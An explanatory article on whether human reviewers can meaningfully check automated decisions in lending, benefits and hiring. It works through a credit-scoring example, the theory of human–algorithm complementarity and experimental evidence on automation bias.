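# Automation bias and reviewer capacity: can people check automated decisions in credit, benefits and employment?

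## What is human review of an automated decision?

In human review of an automated decision, an employee confirms or changes a result that software has produced about a person. Banks use it for loan applications, public agencies for benefit claims, and employers for job applications and dismissals. The process is much the same in each case. Software turns a person's records into a score, a rule turns the score into a recommendation, and an employee approves the recommendation or declines to. This review is often the main safeguard against a wrong result, so it matters what the employee can see, how much time they have for each case, and what they have the power to change.

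### One refused loan, step by step

The process is easiest to follow in credit, because bank regulators have described it in detail. The applicant below and her figures are invented, but the steps come from two American manuals for bank examiners.

Suppose a woman asks her bank for an unsecured loan. *Retail Lending* (2021), a handbook from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, says that banks usually get an applicant's borrowing history from a credit bureau's file and her income, housing and employment details from her application form. How complete the bureau's file is depends on what other lenders report. *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation chapter on credit cards whose text dates from March 2007, describes one gap that can do harm. Some lenders have not reported their customers' credit limits, and a scoring model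 may then use the customer's highest past balance in place of the limit. Suppose the woman owes $1,800 on a card with a $5,000 limit, so she is using 36% of her available credit. If the limit is missing from her file and her highest past balance was $2,000, the software computes 90%, and she appears to have almost run out of credit.

The software uses such data to compute a *score*, a number or grade that predicts an outcome, in this case default. To build the model, analysts take a sample of past accounts (the FDIC says at least 1,000 good ones, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants is normal), work out which characteristics went with which result, and assign points to each possible answer. A new applicant's score is the sum of her points. The scores mainly rank people by risk. To turn the ranking into a default rate, the bank has to compare it with its own experience, and the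 predicted rate can differ a good deal from the actual one. In the FDIC's example, a credit bureau's chart predicts one bad account in 20 at a score where the bank is finding five in 20.

The applicant scores 612, but she would have scored 650 with the true credit limit on file. The bank's *threshold*, the score at which the recommended decision changes from refuse to grant, is 620. Management sets this threshold, which bankers call a cut-off, by weighing the revenue from extra approvals against the extra losses. A bank that wants to grow can lower it and accept more defaults. Wherever the threshold lies, some decisions will turn out wrong. A *false refusal* turns away someone who would have repaid, and a *false approval* is a loan to someone who then fails to repay. Raising the threshold produces more false refusals and fewer false approvals. The bank eventually sees its false approvals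 as unpaid debts, but it does not see its false refusals, because refused applicants never get the chance to repay. Analysts have to make assumptions about how those applicants would have behaved, since lending to them to find out would cost too much.

The system can then return one of four results listed by the OCC: automatic approval, automatic refusal, recommended approval or recommended refusal. Most applications for unsecured loans are approved or refused automatically, and many bank managers like to handle as many as possible this way because it is cheap. Recommended approvals and refusals generally go to an employee. Some banks also set a band of scores within which a person must use judgement. If this bank's band runs from 600 to 640, the applicant's score of 612 leads to a recommended refusal, and her application goes into an employee's queue.

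The employee who opens her file is the *reviewer*, the person who must confirm or change the automated result before or after it takes effect. Whether he can find the error depends largely on what his screen shows. If it shows only a score of 612, a threshold of 620 and the word "decline", he has no way to discover the missing credit limit. If it also shows the bureau's file, he may notice a blank field. He would still have to know that a blank there can lower the score, and then get the true figure, perhaps by phoning the applicant and asking for a card statement. If the screen gives "high balances relative to limits" as the reason for the score, that could make matters worse, because the refusal would look well founded.

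He then confirms the result or makes an *override*, a decision that departs from it. Lenders call it a low-side override when he grants a loan to an applicant who scores below the threshold, and a high-side override when he refuses one who scores above it, for example because of a recent bankruptcy. The argument for allowing overrides is that they bring in information the scoring system did not consider. The FDIC accepts this but thinks that a high volume of overrides amounts to having no cut-off and makes it hard to tell whether the scoring system is any good. The OCC is also cautious, and classes overrides as policy exceptions, which banks should limit, track and report. These rules are sensible for protecting a bank's solvency, but they also mean that a reviewer's decision is entered in an exceptions report only if it departs from the score.

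In this case the reviewer confirms the decision, the bank sends the applicant a notice, and it is then up to her to challenge it. If the notice mentions high balances relative to limits, she can see that something is wrong and produce a statement, but if it says only that she did not meet the bank's criteria, she has little to argue with. "You need the explanation to make the appeal," as one American participant put it in *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), a qualitative study based on workshops about decisions by AI. An appeal puts the file before another reviewer, which raises the same doubts about screen, time and authority. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) also points out that organisations designed their existing complaint procedures to deal with human errors and biases. An appeals officer who is used to asking whether a colleague was careless or unfair may find nothing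 to criticise in one who followed the score correctly.

### Which cases a person sees

The applicant's file reached a reviewer because her score fell inside the band. Other organisations choose files for review in other ways, and the method they use determines which errors anyone can find.

Some review procedures require an employee to approve every case before the result takes effect. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare this employee to a gate, because no decision is issued without him. They contrast the gate with a switch, a person who can stop or alter a result that would otherwise take effect. If the reviewer is away from his desk, a required approval holds up every case, while a one-hour right of veto lets every case through. Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as a gate however routine it has become, so the term describes a reviewer's place in the process,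 not whether he reads the file.

Reviewing only flagged cases is much cheaper, but the flag often depends on the same score that the reviewer has to check. If the missing credit limit had lowered the applicant's score to 595 instead of 612, she would have fallen below the review band and the bank would have refused her automatically. In a scheme like this, a larger error in the data can make review less likely.

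Review on complaint begins after the decision has taken effect, and only if the person asks for it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) objects that this places the burden on people whom the decision has already harmed, and that a remedy can arrive so slowly that they suffer the full harm anyway. Complaints are also more likely to reveal false refusals than false approvals, because people who have received a loan have little reason to complain.

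Review counts as happening before the decision if the reviewer can still change the result before it takes effect, and after the decision if not. How much time passes is secondary. A bank that holds a day's refusals overnight and has somebody read them in the morning before it sends the letters is reviewing beforehand. A bank that sends the letters at once and reads a sample in the morning is reviewing afterwards, even though the reader may see the files sooner.

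Much of the literature instead describes people as in, on or over "the loop". In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors and steps in for exceptions, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. Someone over the loop might discover that a lender refuses suspiciously many people from one district, but too late to help the first applicants refused. Baum and Laux complain that writers apply "in the loop" to arrangements with little in common, from an annotator who labels training data to a manager who could in theory overrule a hiring recommendation. Stating which cases a person sees, and when, is safer than relying on these terms.

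### Why require a person at all?

A bank that trusts its automated scores could make decisions without a human reviewer. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles that lawmakers may have in mind when they require a person, including taking over in an emergency, slowing a process down and preserving someone's job. In decisions about credit, benefits and work, the most important roles are catching errors, giving the individual a hearing, and being answerable for the decision.

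An automated decision can be wrong in several ways. The software may have a fact wrong, like the missing credit limit, which a reviewer can settle with a document. It may have the facts right but misjudge an unusual case, such as an applicant whose missed payments all date from one stay in hospital. Correcting that takes judgement and the freedom to use it. Or the score may be statistically accurate but reflect a bias that society does not accept. Bias is the hardest error for a reviewer to find, because unequal treatment only shows up when many files are compared.

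One argument for a hearing is that people should be able to tell their side of the story, which they can do only if they know the reasons against them. A person can give satisfying reasons, which software often cannot. Another argument is from dignity, and Crootof and colleagues divide it into two versions. On the strong version, a decision by software reduces someone to data, and the mere presence of a human shows respect. On the weaker version, the human matters because of what they can do, such as take account of individual circumstances or let the applicant contest the result. The weaker version is easier to defend, and the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, whom they cite, dismisses the strong one as "neo-Luddite". A courteous conversation that ends in the wrong refusal still has some worth if the strong version is right, but very little if only the weaker one is.

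Answerability means that a court, a manager or the applicant can ask a particular person to explain the decision. Crootof and colleagues think this is fair when that person has the power, information, judgement and time to decide. A person who lacks these becomes what M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for a result they could not affect.

A review can serve one of these purposes and fail another. Suppose the reviewer phones the refused applicant, listens for ten minutes, explains the decision, and then confirms it because he cannot open the bureau's file. She has had a hearing, but the error remains. If a clerk instead fills in the missing credit limit overnight and her score rises to 650, the error is corrected without a hearing. A manager who signs a list of 300 refusals every afternoon is formally answerable for each of them, but the people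 on the list have had neither a check nor a hearing. Crootof and colleagues call someone whose presence merely demonstrates that something has been done a "stand-in", and they suspect that many of the people now in such processes are stand-ins. Data protection law is meant to exclude them. Under the UK Information Commissioner's draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, a decision without *meaningful* human involvement counts as solely automated.

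### When does review work as an error check?

A reviewer can miss errors in automated decisions for three reasons. He may defer to the software's output instead of checking the evidence himself, which psychologists call automation bias. He may lack time, because the length of the queue limits how long he can spend on each file. And he may lack the information that would reveal the error. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, give a similar list for AI systems in general. An overseer needs access to the relevant cues, has to notice them and interpret them correctly, and then needs the authority and practical means to intervene. They also point to productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of the software's output. These obstacles probably reinforce each other, since a reviewer who is short of time has more reason to defer, and one who sees only the score has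 no evidence to check it against.

By a reasonable standard, human review works as an error check if it corrects more wrong decisions than it creates. Reviewers need not be perfect, but catching an occasional error is not enough, because they can also change correct decisions to wrong ones. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight can itself introduce inaccuracies and biases.

If an automated system gets E of the reviewed cases wrong, and the reviewer corrects C of those errors but changes N right results to wrong ones, E − C + N wrong decisions remain. Review therefore reduces errors only if C is larger than N. When a decision has just two possible outcomes, every override either corrects an error or introduces one, so review reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right.

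Take 1,000 cases, of which the software has 100 wrong, and three invented reviewers:

| Reviewer | Overrides | Errors corrected (C) | Errors created (N) | Wrong decisions left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confirms everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Overrides rarely | 50 | 30 | 20 | 90 |
| Overrides often | 200 | 80 | 120 | 140 |

The reviewer with 50 overrides misses 70 of the 100 errors and still meets the standard. The reviewer with 200 finds most of the errors and looks by far the most vigilant, but he introduces more errors than he corrects. The number of overrides alone is therefore a poor measure of the quality of a review.

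The net-correction standard is modest because it compares the reviewed decisions only with what the software would have decided alone. Gaube and colleagues describe a more demanding goal, in which the person and the system together do better than either would separately. A reviewer could meet the net-correction standard and still do worse than he would have with the file and no score.

Counting every error as one also treats all errors as equally serious, which lenders would dispute. If a false approval costs a bank five times as much as a false refusal, a reviewer who approves loans below the threshold must be right more than five times in six for the bank to gain. An applicant would weigh the two errors differently.

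An automated decision can be wrong because it relies on an incorrect fact or because it makes a mistaken prediction. Refusing the applicant was wrong by the bank's own rule, because with her true credit limit she would have scored 650 and got the loan. An auditor could establish that from a card statement. But nobody will find out whether she would have repaid, because the bank refused her. Mistakes of fact are therefore much easier to count than mistaken predictions, and a figure for errors corrected means little unless readers know which kind it counts.

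## What can a reviewer add who sees only a score and a threshold?

A reviewer who sees only that an applicant scored 612 against a threshold of 620 has no reason to treat her differently from anyone else who scored 612. If the score is accurate in a particular sense, and mistakes are equally serious for every applicant, he cannot improve on the software, however careful he is.

### The score-only argument

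The arithmetic is simpler if the score is a default risk, so that lower is better. The score is *calibrated* if predicted default rates match actual ones, so that among applicants with a score of 30%, for example, 30% default.

Suppose a loan earns the bank $100 if the customer repays and loses $300 if she defaults. At a default risk of r, the expected profit is 100(1 − r) − 300r, or 100 − 400r, which is positive only if r is below 25%. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) derives the general formula from the costs and benefits of each decision. If a refusal earns and costs nothing, the threshold is the gain from a repaid loan divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from a default, here 100/400. The derivation assumes that the lender cares only about the average result and that the costs are the same for everyone.

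If the reviewer sees only a score s, his decision can depend only on s and on chance, such as his mood or a coin toss. If he approves an applicant with that score with probability p, the expected profit is p × (100 − 400s). The bracket is positive when s is below 25%, so the best p is 1 below that score and 0 above it. He therefore can't do better than apply a threshold of 25%, as the software already does. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, show that a threshold is the best rule for such a reviewer whenever right decisions are worth more than wrong ones. For lending, *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) shows that if a bank has fixed the share of applicants it will approve, a threshold is still essentially the only policy that maximises its return.

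A reviewer who sees only a score and a threshold can repeat the system's rule, apply a different threshold, or add noise. Suppose 100 refused applicants each have a score of 30%. Seventy of them would repay, so refusing them all produces 70 false refusals, but the reviewer cannot tell from the score which 70. If he approves everyone, the bank earns $7,000 from the good loans and loses $9,000 on the bad ones. If he tosses a coin for each applicant, the bank loses $1,000 on average. Approving everyone would correct 70 errors and create 30, which meets the net-correction standard, but the bank would lose money because each default costs three times what a good loan earns. An hour per file would not help him if the file contained only the score.

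Random overrides have one use, which is to show whether refused applicants would have repaid. In this example, 100 random approvals would cost about $2,000, and their default rate would typically be within five percentage points of the true rate for all refused applicants. This is a reasonable experiment if the bank plans it and records the results, but a reviewer who overrides on a whim is unlikely to do either.

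### What payslips add

Suppose the reviewer also reads the payslips of the same 100 people and finds a good sign, such as steady pay from one employer, for 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would default.

| Payslips | Would repay | Would default | Total | Default rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good sign | 56 | 6 | 62 | 9.7% |
| No good sign | 14 | 24 | 38 | 63.2% |
| All | 70 | 30 | 100 | 30% |

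The 62 people with a good sign default at 9.7%, well below 25%, so the reviewer should approve them and refuse the other 38. The bank earns $5,600 from those who repay and loses $1,800 on those who default, for a profit of $3,800. Using the score alone, it could do no better than zero. The reviewer still makes 20 mistakes, approving six people who default and refusing 14 who would have repaid.

The whole gain comes from the payslips. Software that combined the same sign correctly with the score would also have made $3,800. The case for a human reviewer is therefore strongest where the useful facts are hard to give to software. *The Value of Context* (2024) models one reason they might be. An algorithm's inputs are fixed in advance and the same for everyone, while a person in conversation can choose each question based on the last answer. The person learns fewer facts, but they may suit the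 case better. A reviewer also doesn't have to forecast better than the algorithm to add something. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) shows that an expert can have information that no algorithm could extract from its data, even when the expert's predictions are much worse.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the *marginal value of information* as the value of two sources together minus the value of the one already available, assuming the decision-maker uses both optimally. The paper applies this to what software adds to a person's knowledge, but the definition works equally well for what a person adds to the software's information. The payslips have a marginal value of $3,800 per 100 applicants, or $38 per applicant. Perfect foresight would be worth $70 per applicant.

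Information has value in this sense only if it can change the decision. If 65% of the defaulters also showed the good sign, the people with the sign would default at a rate of 25.8%. The payslips would still help predict risk, but their marginal value would be zero because the bank should still refuse everyone. Their value also depends on the score. For an applicant scored at a 60% risk of default, the original good sign lowers the risk to 27%, which is still too high. If the sign is equally reliable at every score, reading payslips can change the right decision only for applicants scored between about 8% and 57%. This is a decent argument for sending a band of middling scores to reviewers, provided that the band is wide enough and the reviewers get the payslips.

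Real organisations do not know figures like 80% and 20%, but they can estimate what their reviewers know. Guo, Wu and colleagues (*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, 2025) fit one model that predicts the outcome from the software's predictions alone, and another that also uses the human decisions. They then work out the best action under each model and compare the payoffs. The difference is the most that the human judgements could add, because it assumes that somebody combines them perfectly with the software's predictions.

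Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, look for the same thing in a different way. They sort cases into groups that no model in a chosen class can distinguish, much like the 100 applicants at 30%. If a person's predictions still track the outcomes within such a group, they are adding something those models miss. The researchers tried this on the diagnosis of partly or fully collapsed lungs from chest X-rays. The physicians did not beat the algorithms on average, but their judgement could improve the predictions for nearly 30% of patients.

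A lender would find these methods harder to use, because it never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Alur and colleagues deliberately stick to tasks such as diagnosis, where the prediction does not affect the outcome. Only experiments can show whether reviewers make good use of extra documents.

### When do a person and a system together beat both?

The payslip reviewer combined his evidence with the score perfectly because he knew exactly how reliable each was. Several theoretical results cover the case where the reviewer lacks that knowledge. They use the more demanding goal that Gaube and colleagues set for oversight, which is that the reviewer and the score together should perform better than either alone. Researchers call this *complementarity*.

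Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, divide cases into types and give the person and the algorithm an average error on each type. The person sees the algorithm's output and puts some weight on their own judgement and the rest on the algorithm. The paper assumes that the combined error on each type depends only on the two separate errors and always lies between them.

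In their example, a doctor grades the severity of a disease on a scale from 0 to 5, and two types of patient are equally common. In all three versions below, the doctor alone is off by 0.75 grades on average and the algorithm by 0.50. Each pair of figures covers the first type of patient, then the second.

| Version | Doctor's error | Algorithm's error | Weight on doctor | Combined average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
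| Relies on the wrong one | 1.00 / 0.50 | 0.35 / 0.65 | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Mostly relies on the right one | 1.00 / 0.50 | 0.35 / 0.65 | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Same weights, more varied errors | 1.15 / 0.35 | 0.20 / 0.80 | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.45 |

Only the last version achieves complementarity. In the middle version, the doctor uses the algorithm sensibly, but the pair still does slightly worse than the algorithm alone because neither has a big enough advantage on any set of cases to make up for the doctor's weaker average performance.

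Donahue and colleagues prove that complementarity is impossible if one party is at least as good on every type of case, if both have constant error rates, or if the person gives his own judgment the same weight in every case. When the algorithm is better on average, complementarity is possible only if the person's average disadvantage multiplied by his average weight is smaller than the covariance between his weight and his relative advantage, and whenever this condition holds, complementarity is achieved. The covariance measures how much more he relies on himself in the cases where he does comparatively well. The product is 0.125 in both the middle and last versions, but the covariance rises from 0.10 to 0.175, so the condition fails in the middle version and holds in the last.

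A reviewer who sees only a score cannot distinguish between applicants with the same score. His instinct may be right about some of them, but he cannot tell which, so he cannot give his judgment more weight in those cases.

Complementarity can also make decisions worse for some cases. In the last version, the error on the second type of patient rises from 0.35 with the doctor alone to 0.46 with the pair. Donahue and colleagues prove that whenever the pair beats both parties, on at least one type of case it does no better than the unaided person.

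Their second assumption excludes some of the most promising cases, though. Amin and colleagues describe a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an algorithm, working from separate evidence, each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. One flag raises the chance of disease to 6.5%, and two raise it to 83.1%. Neither flag alone would justify treatment, but both together might, so the doctor and the algorithm can do better together than either would alone on the same patients.

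*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) drops that assumption and reaches a more pessimistic result. It supposes that two or more parties each give a calibrated probability, that a fixed rule turns these probabilities into a yes or a no, and that a wrong yes counts the same as a wrong no. It calls a rule reliable if, in every population, the rule is at least as accurate as the *least* accurate party. The paper proves that every reliable rule always follows the same party, except possibly when another party is completely certain.

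Surprisingly, averaging two calibrated estimates can go wrong, as an invented group of 120 loan applicants shows. Each estimate is an applicant's chance of repaying the loan.

| Applicants | Software's estimate | Reviewer's estimate | Number who repay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 | 90% | 90% | 90 |
| 10 | 90% | 20% | 0 |
| 10 | 20% | 90% | 0 |
| 10 | 20% | 20% | 4 |

Two calibrated parties each give 100 applicants a 90% chance of repaying, and 90 of those repay. Each gives the other 20 applicants a 20% chance, and four of those repay. If the bank approves everyone above 50%, it makes 14 mistakes using either party's estimates alone. If it averages the two estimates, or follows whichever is further from 50%, it approves all 20 applicants on whom the parties disagree and makes 24 mistakes. A bank with records of past disagreements would know to refuse an applicant whenever either party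 was pessimistic, and would make only four mistakes.

The theorem shows that every rule of this kind fails in some population, though averaging may still work well in most of them. Peng and colleagues name two ways to avoid this problem. The parties' predictions may be independent, which nobody can ensure when a person and a program look at the same applicant, or the organisation can collect data on how the two behave jointly. The exception for certainty also suggests limiting reviewers to overriding obvious errors. A card statement proving that the credit limit is missing from the file comes close to qualifying, but a strong hunch does not, because even a calibrated 95% prediction may be badly wrong in the cases where the software disagrees.

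Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez find a related problem when a reviewer has information of his own and treats a higher confidence value from the software as a stronger reason to agree. Although this seems rational, in some settings no such policy is optimal, even with perfectly calibrated values. The values are right on average over all his cases, but among the cases he is unsure about, a higher value may not mean that the outcome is more likely. They propose calibrating the software separately for each level of the reviewer's own confidence, which requires recording his view before he sees the score.

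*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) gives a more hopeful result for a person and a model who exchange predictions repeatedly. If each party's predictions are calibrated given the other's last message, and both learn the true outcome after each case, they come to agree in most cases, and the agreed predictions are more accurate than either party's first ones. The guarantee is loose, since it allows up to 1,000 rounds for the two to agree to within ten percentage points in 90% of cases. Real exchanges might be far shorter, but a loan officer usually sees one score once and never learns what happened to the people he refused.

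### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose the score of 30% already takes steady pay into account. The reviewer does not know this, so when he sees steady pay on the payslip, he lowers his estimate of the risk to 9.7% and approves the loan. The true risk is still 30%, and the bank loses $20 on average on such a loan. His mistake is *correlation neglect*, treating two sources as independent when they draw on the same evidence.

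Amin and colleagues build their framework around this mistake. They show that, for a broad class of error measures, the benefit of giving a person the software's output equals the output's marginal value minus a penalty for using it imperfectly. If the penalty exceeds the marginal value, the person would have decided better without the output. Someone who combined the output perfectly with their other information would never be worse off for seeing it.

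To find out when the penalty outweighs the benefit, they assume that the person and the software each average a selection of clues from a common pool. The *overlap* is the share of the software's clues that the person already has. If it is below one half, the output always helps him, even though he counts some evidence twice. Above one half, weak software makes his decisions worse. Suppose the overlap is two thirds and his own evidence is as precise as what everyone knew beforehand. The software then harms his decisions if it is less than about two thirds as precise as he is. If it is between about two thirds and 1.1 times as precise, the person and the software do best together, and above that the software does best alone. With an overlap above 75%, the pair is never the best choice.

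These cut-offs depend on strong assumptions. The clues have normally distributed errors, and the penalty for a mistake is the square of its size. The person knows how precise each source is, misjudges only how much the sources overlap, and never learns from experience. A choice between granting and refusing a loan carries different penalties, so a bank should not adopt 75% as a rule. But double counting can occur without these assumptions, as the payslip shows. Telling reviewers which facts the score already includes could be a simple way to reduce it.

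### Where the score-only argument can fail

The argument assumed that the score is calibrated, but real scores may not be. If the applicants scored at 30% actually default at 20%, approving all 100 earns the bank $2,000, and a reviewer would be right to override every refusal. But the reviewer would need evidence from outside the score, such as the bank's own default records. Once somebody has that evidence, correcting the score or moving the threshold for everyone is better than relying on each reviewer to adjust.

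Calibration also doesn't guarantee good lending decisions. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that a bank could score people on their neighbourhood alone, ignoring income and credit history. Even if those scores were calibrated, the bank could deny loans to creditworthy people in high-risk areas, much as in the illegal practice of redlining. A threshold may be the best way to use such a crude score and still be a poor way to lend. For a single threshold to be the best policy overall, *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) requires the score to closely approximate the true probability given everything known about the person.

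A reviewer can sometimes improve on a crude score by using extra information. In data from Broward County, Florida, Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women with a score of seven on COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, reoffended less than 50% of the time, while men with the same score did so more than 60% of the time. A judge who knew this could reasonably discount a woman's score, and they cite anecdotal evidence that some judges do. But such a judge is using the defendant's sex and local reoffending rates as well as the score.

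Much the same is true when costs differ between people. If a guarantor would cover part of one applicant's debt, so that her default would cost the bank $150 instead of $300, the right threshold for her is 40%, and she should get the loan if her risk of default is 30%. The reviewer can act on this only if he knows about the guarantor.

A reviewer who sees only scores can still add something if they see many of them. Suppose the software normally refuses one applicant in ten, and one morning it refuses 15 out of 40. If the applications are unrelated, the probability of at least 15 refusals is less than 1 in 100,000. Perhaps a card company has stopped reporting credit limits. The reviewer could not have noticed the jump in refusals from any single score, so the argument about one score at a time does not apply.

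The reviewer cannot tell from the run of refusals which of the 15 are wrong, and the run might have an innocent cause, such as an advertisement that attracted riskier customers, so overriding all 15 would be risky. The sensible response is to hold the decisions and ask someone to check the data, but he needs the authority to stop the process. One person must also see enough of the scores to notice the run. If the bank divides the 40 applications among ten reviewers, each sees one or two refusals and has little reason for suspicion, whereas a simple program that counts refusals would flag the run.

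## How strongly do people defer to automated advice?

Extra documents help a reviewer only if he reads them. Suppose his screen links to the credit bureau's file, which is missing the applicant's credit limit, and he confirms the refusal without opening the file. This is automation bias, which also includes assuming nothing is wrong because the software raised no flag. Many experiments have found automation bias, some with large effects. In others, people ignored good advice or followed it mainly when it matched what they already thought, so no single figure describes how much people defer.

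### Bias, complacency and sensible reliance

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. An *error of commission* is acting on a wrong automated recommendation, as when a reviewer refuses an applicant because the screen shows "decline". An *error of omission* is failing to act because the system raised no flag, as when a benefits clerk pays a claim with an obvious mistake because the software that normally marks suspicious claims did not mark it.

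In an influential 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey described *complacency*, a concept closely related to automation bias, as poorer detection of a system's malfunctions than people achieve when they do the task by hand. Complacency concerns how closely someone watches the system, while automation bias concerns how they decide. The two are hard to separate in practice, and Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, use the terms interchangeably.

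Following the software isn't always a mistake. If it is right in 95 cases out of 100 and the reviewer alone would be right in 80, the reviewer makes five mistakes by always agreeing and 20 by always trusting their own judgment. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, accept that deference can be rational. They speak of automation bias only where evidence against the output was accessible, meaning that someone with the right expertise could have recognised it with a proper effort. A blank field in a file one click away counts as accessible, but a fact that would take a week of letters to establish does not, nor does evidence that an unreasonable workload left the reviewer no time to read. Much bad review therefore falls outside this definition.

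### What an experiment needs

The early research was on pilots. In a 1992 simulator study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, which Jovchevski and colleagues describe, pilots with an engine fire received an instruction from an automated checklist to shut down the engine that was not burning, and 75% of them did. Among pilots with a traditional checklist, 25% made the same error. A quarter of the pilots would apparently have made the error without the automation, so it does not explain every wrong shutdown.

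Linda Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick made a similar comparison in 1999, using a simulated flight task in a laboratory. People with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at monitoring than people with no aid. They missed events that the aid did not report, and they followed its wrong instructions even when accurate instruments contradicted them.

If the advice is always right, deferring and judging well lead to the same answers, so a control group is not enough to tell them apart. Researchers need cases with wrong advice to measure the harm from deference, and cases with right advice to see whether that harm outweighs the help. These invented figures give the share of decisions that reviewers get wrong.

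| Software's advice | Reviewers who don't see it | Reviewers who see it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | 30% | 50% |
| Right | 20% | 8% |

Wrong advice raises reviewers' error rate by 20 percentage points, and right advice lowers it by 12. If the software is wrong in 10% of cases, reviewers make mistakes in 12.2% of all cases with the advice and 21% without it. If it is wrong in half the cases, they make mistakes in 29% with the advice and 25% without it. Advice increases the overall error rate when more than 37.5% of it is wrong. An experimenter can therefore make advice appear to help or harm the same reviewers by choosing how often the software errs, and some choose a high rate. In one study of heart-trace readings in Romeo and Conti's review, half of the automated diagnoses were wrong in the condition that gave physicians a single diagnosis.

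The most common measure in that review is how often people agree with wrong recommendations. Some researchers count how often people switch their answer to match the software's. Others calculate the *weight of advice*, which is the change in someone's estimate divided by the gap between their first estimate and the advice. If a reviewer first puts an applicant's risk at 20%, sees a score of 40% and settles on 30%, the weight is 0.5. This measures how much the score influenced him, but not whether he was right to change his estimate.

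### Failing to look and failing to believe

Researchers have disagreed about why people defer. Skitka and colleagues argued in 2000 that people use automation to save mental effort, and found only a weak link between errors of commission and a belief that computers decide better. Parasuraman and Manzey put more emphasis on excessive trust. They also noted that there was little evidence on whether people who make errors of commission give too little weight to contradictory evidence or never properly take it in.

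Jovchevski and colleagues use this gap to distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the *weak* form, a person follows the software without consulting evidence that contradicts it, and in the *strong* form, they follow it despite having seen that evidence. Persuading a reviewer to open the file will therefore help only with the weak form.

Their example of the weak form is a 2017 experiment by David Lyell and colleagues, in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs in a simulated system. In simple scenarios, wrong advice led to 33.3% more omission errors and 65.8% more commission errors than no advice, partly because students with advice looked up less of the information that could have exposed the mistake.

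In an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues (2025), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples with and without AI assistance. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts abandoned their own assessment in favour of a conflicting one from the AI. This improved 29 of the estimates but replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in the other 38, about 7% of all assisted estimates. A trust game run by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) found a much larger effect. Among players who thought their partner very unlikely to cooperate, only 6% cooperated without advice, but 44% did so after receiving advice to cooperate that was labelled as coming from an AI. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect.

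People who are unsure of their own judgement may reasonably trust the software more. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that deferring can still be biased, and give the example of a loan officer who thinks, without much confidence, that a small-business applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy. The scoring system rates her as high risk. He knows that its data contain too few gig workers, but he defers because it is usually accurate. They call this biased, however confident he is, because he had a specific reason to distrust the score in this case. That seems right for the loan officer, but the argument is less convincing for the pathologists. Chance could easily produce a split of 29 to 38, so nobody could have known from those cases that switching was a bad policy.

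### Who corrects a wrong mark?

Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants, published between January 2015 and April 2025. Eleven were in healthcare, three each in finance and public administration, and two in human resources. The tasks and measures vary so much that an average effect would mean little. The selection also leans towards deference, because the search terms included "automation bias" and "over-reliance" but not algorithm aversion, and the reviewers excluded preprints and conference papers. The review is therefore more useful for learning when people defer than for estimating how often they do.

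Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The least experienced were right 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These gaps overstate the harm from wrong advice because they compare it with correct advice instead of no advice. Part of each gap may come from correct suggestions helping the radiologists.

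An experiment published in *PNAS Nexus* is closer to office work. In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to check the marking of one student exercise. Every teacher saw a deliberately wrong mark of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the student's five answers were correct. In a harsh version, four answers were correct and the work deserved 8. In a lenient version, only one was correct and the work deserved 2. The researchers randomised both the version and the apparent source of the mark, which was either a human colleague or an AI. They then measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the deserved one, so a teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points off.

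When the mark was too harsh, teachers were off by an average of 1.38 points if they thought a colleague had given it and 1.58 points if they thought an AI had, a raw difference of about 14%. After adjusting for the teachers' characteristics and location, Goulas and colleagues estimated the difference at 0.30 points, or 22%. When the mark was too lenient, the averages were 1.93 points for the colleague and 1.81 for the AI. That difference could easily be chance, and the 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from −0.63 to 0.41. But a combined analysis found that the effect of the AI label depended on whether the mark was too harsh or too lenient.

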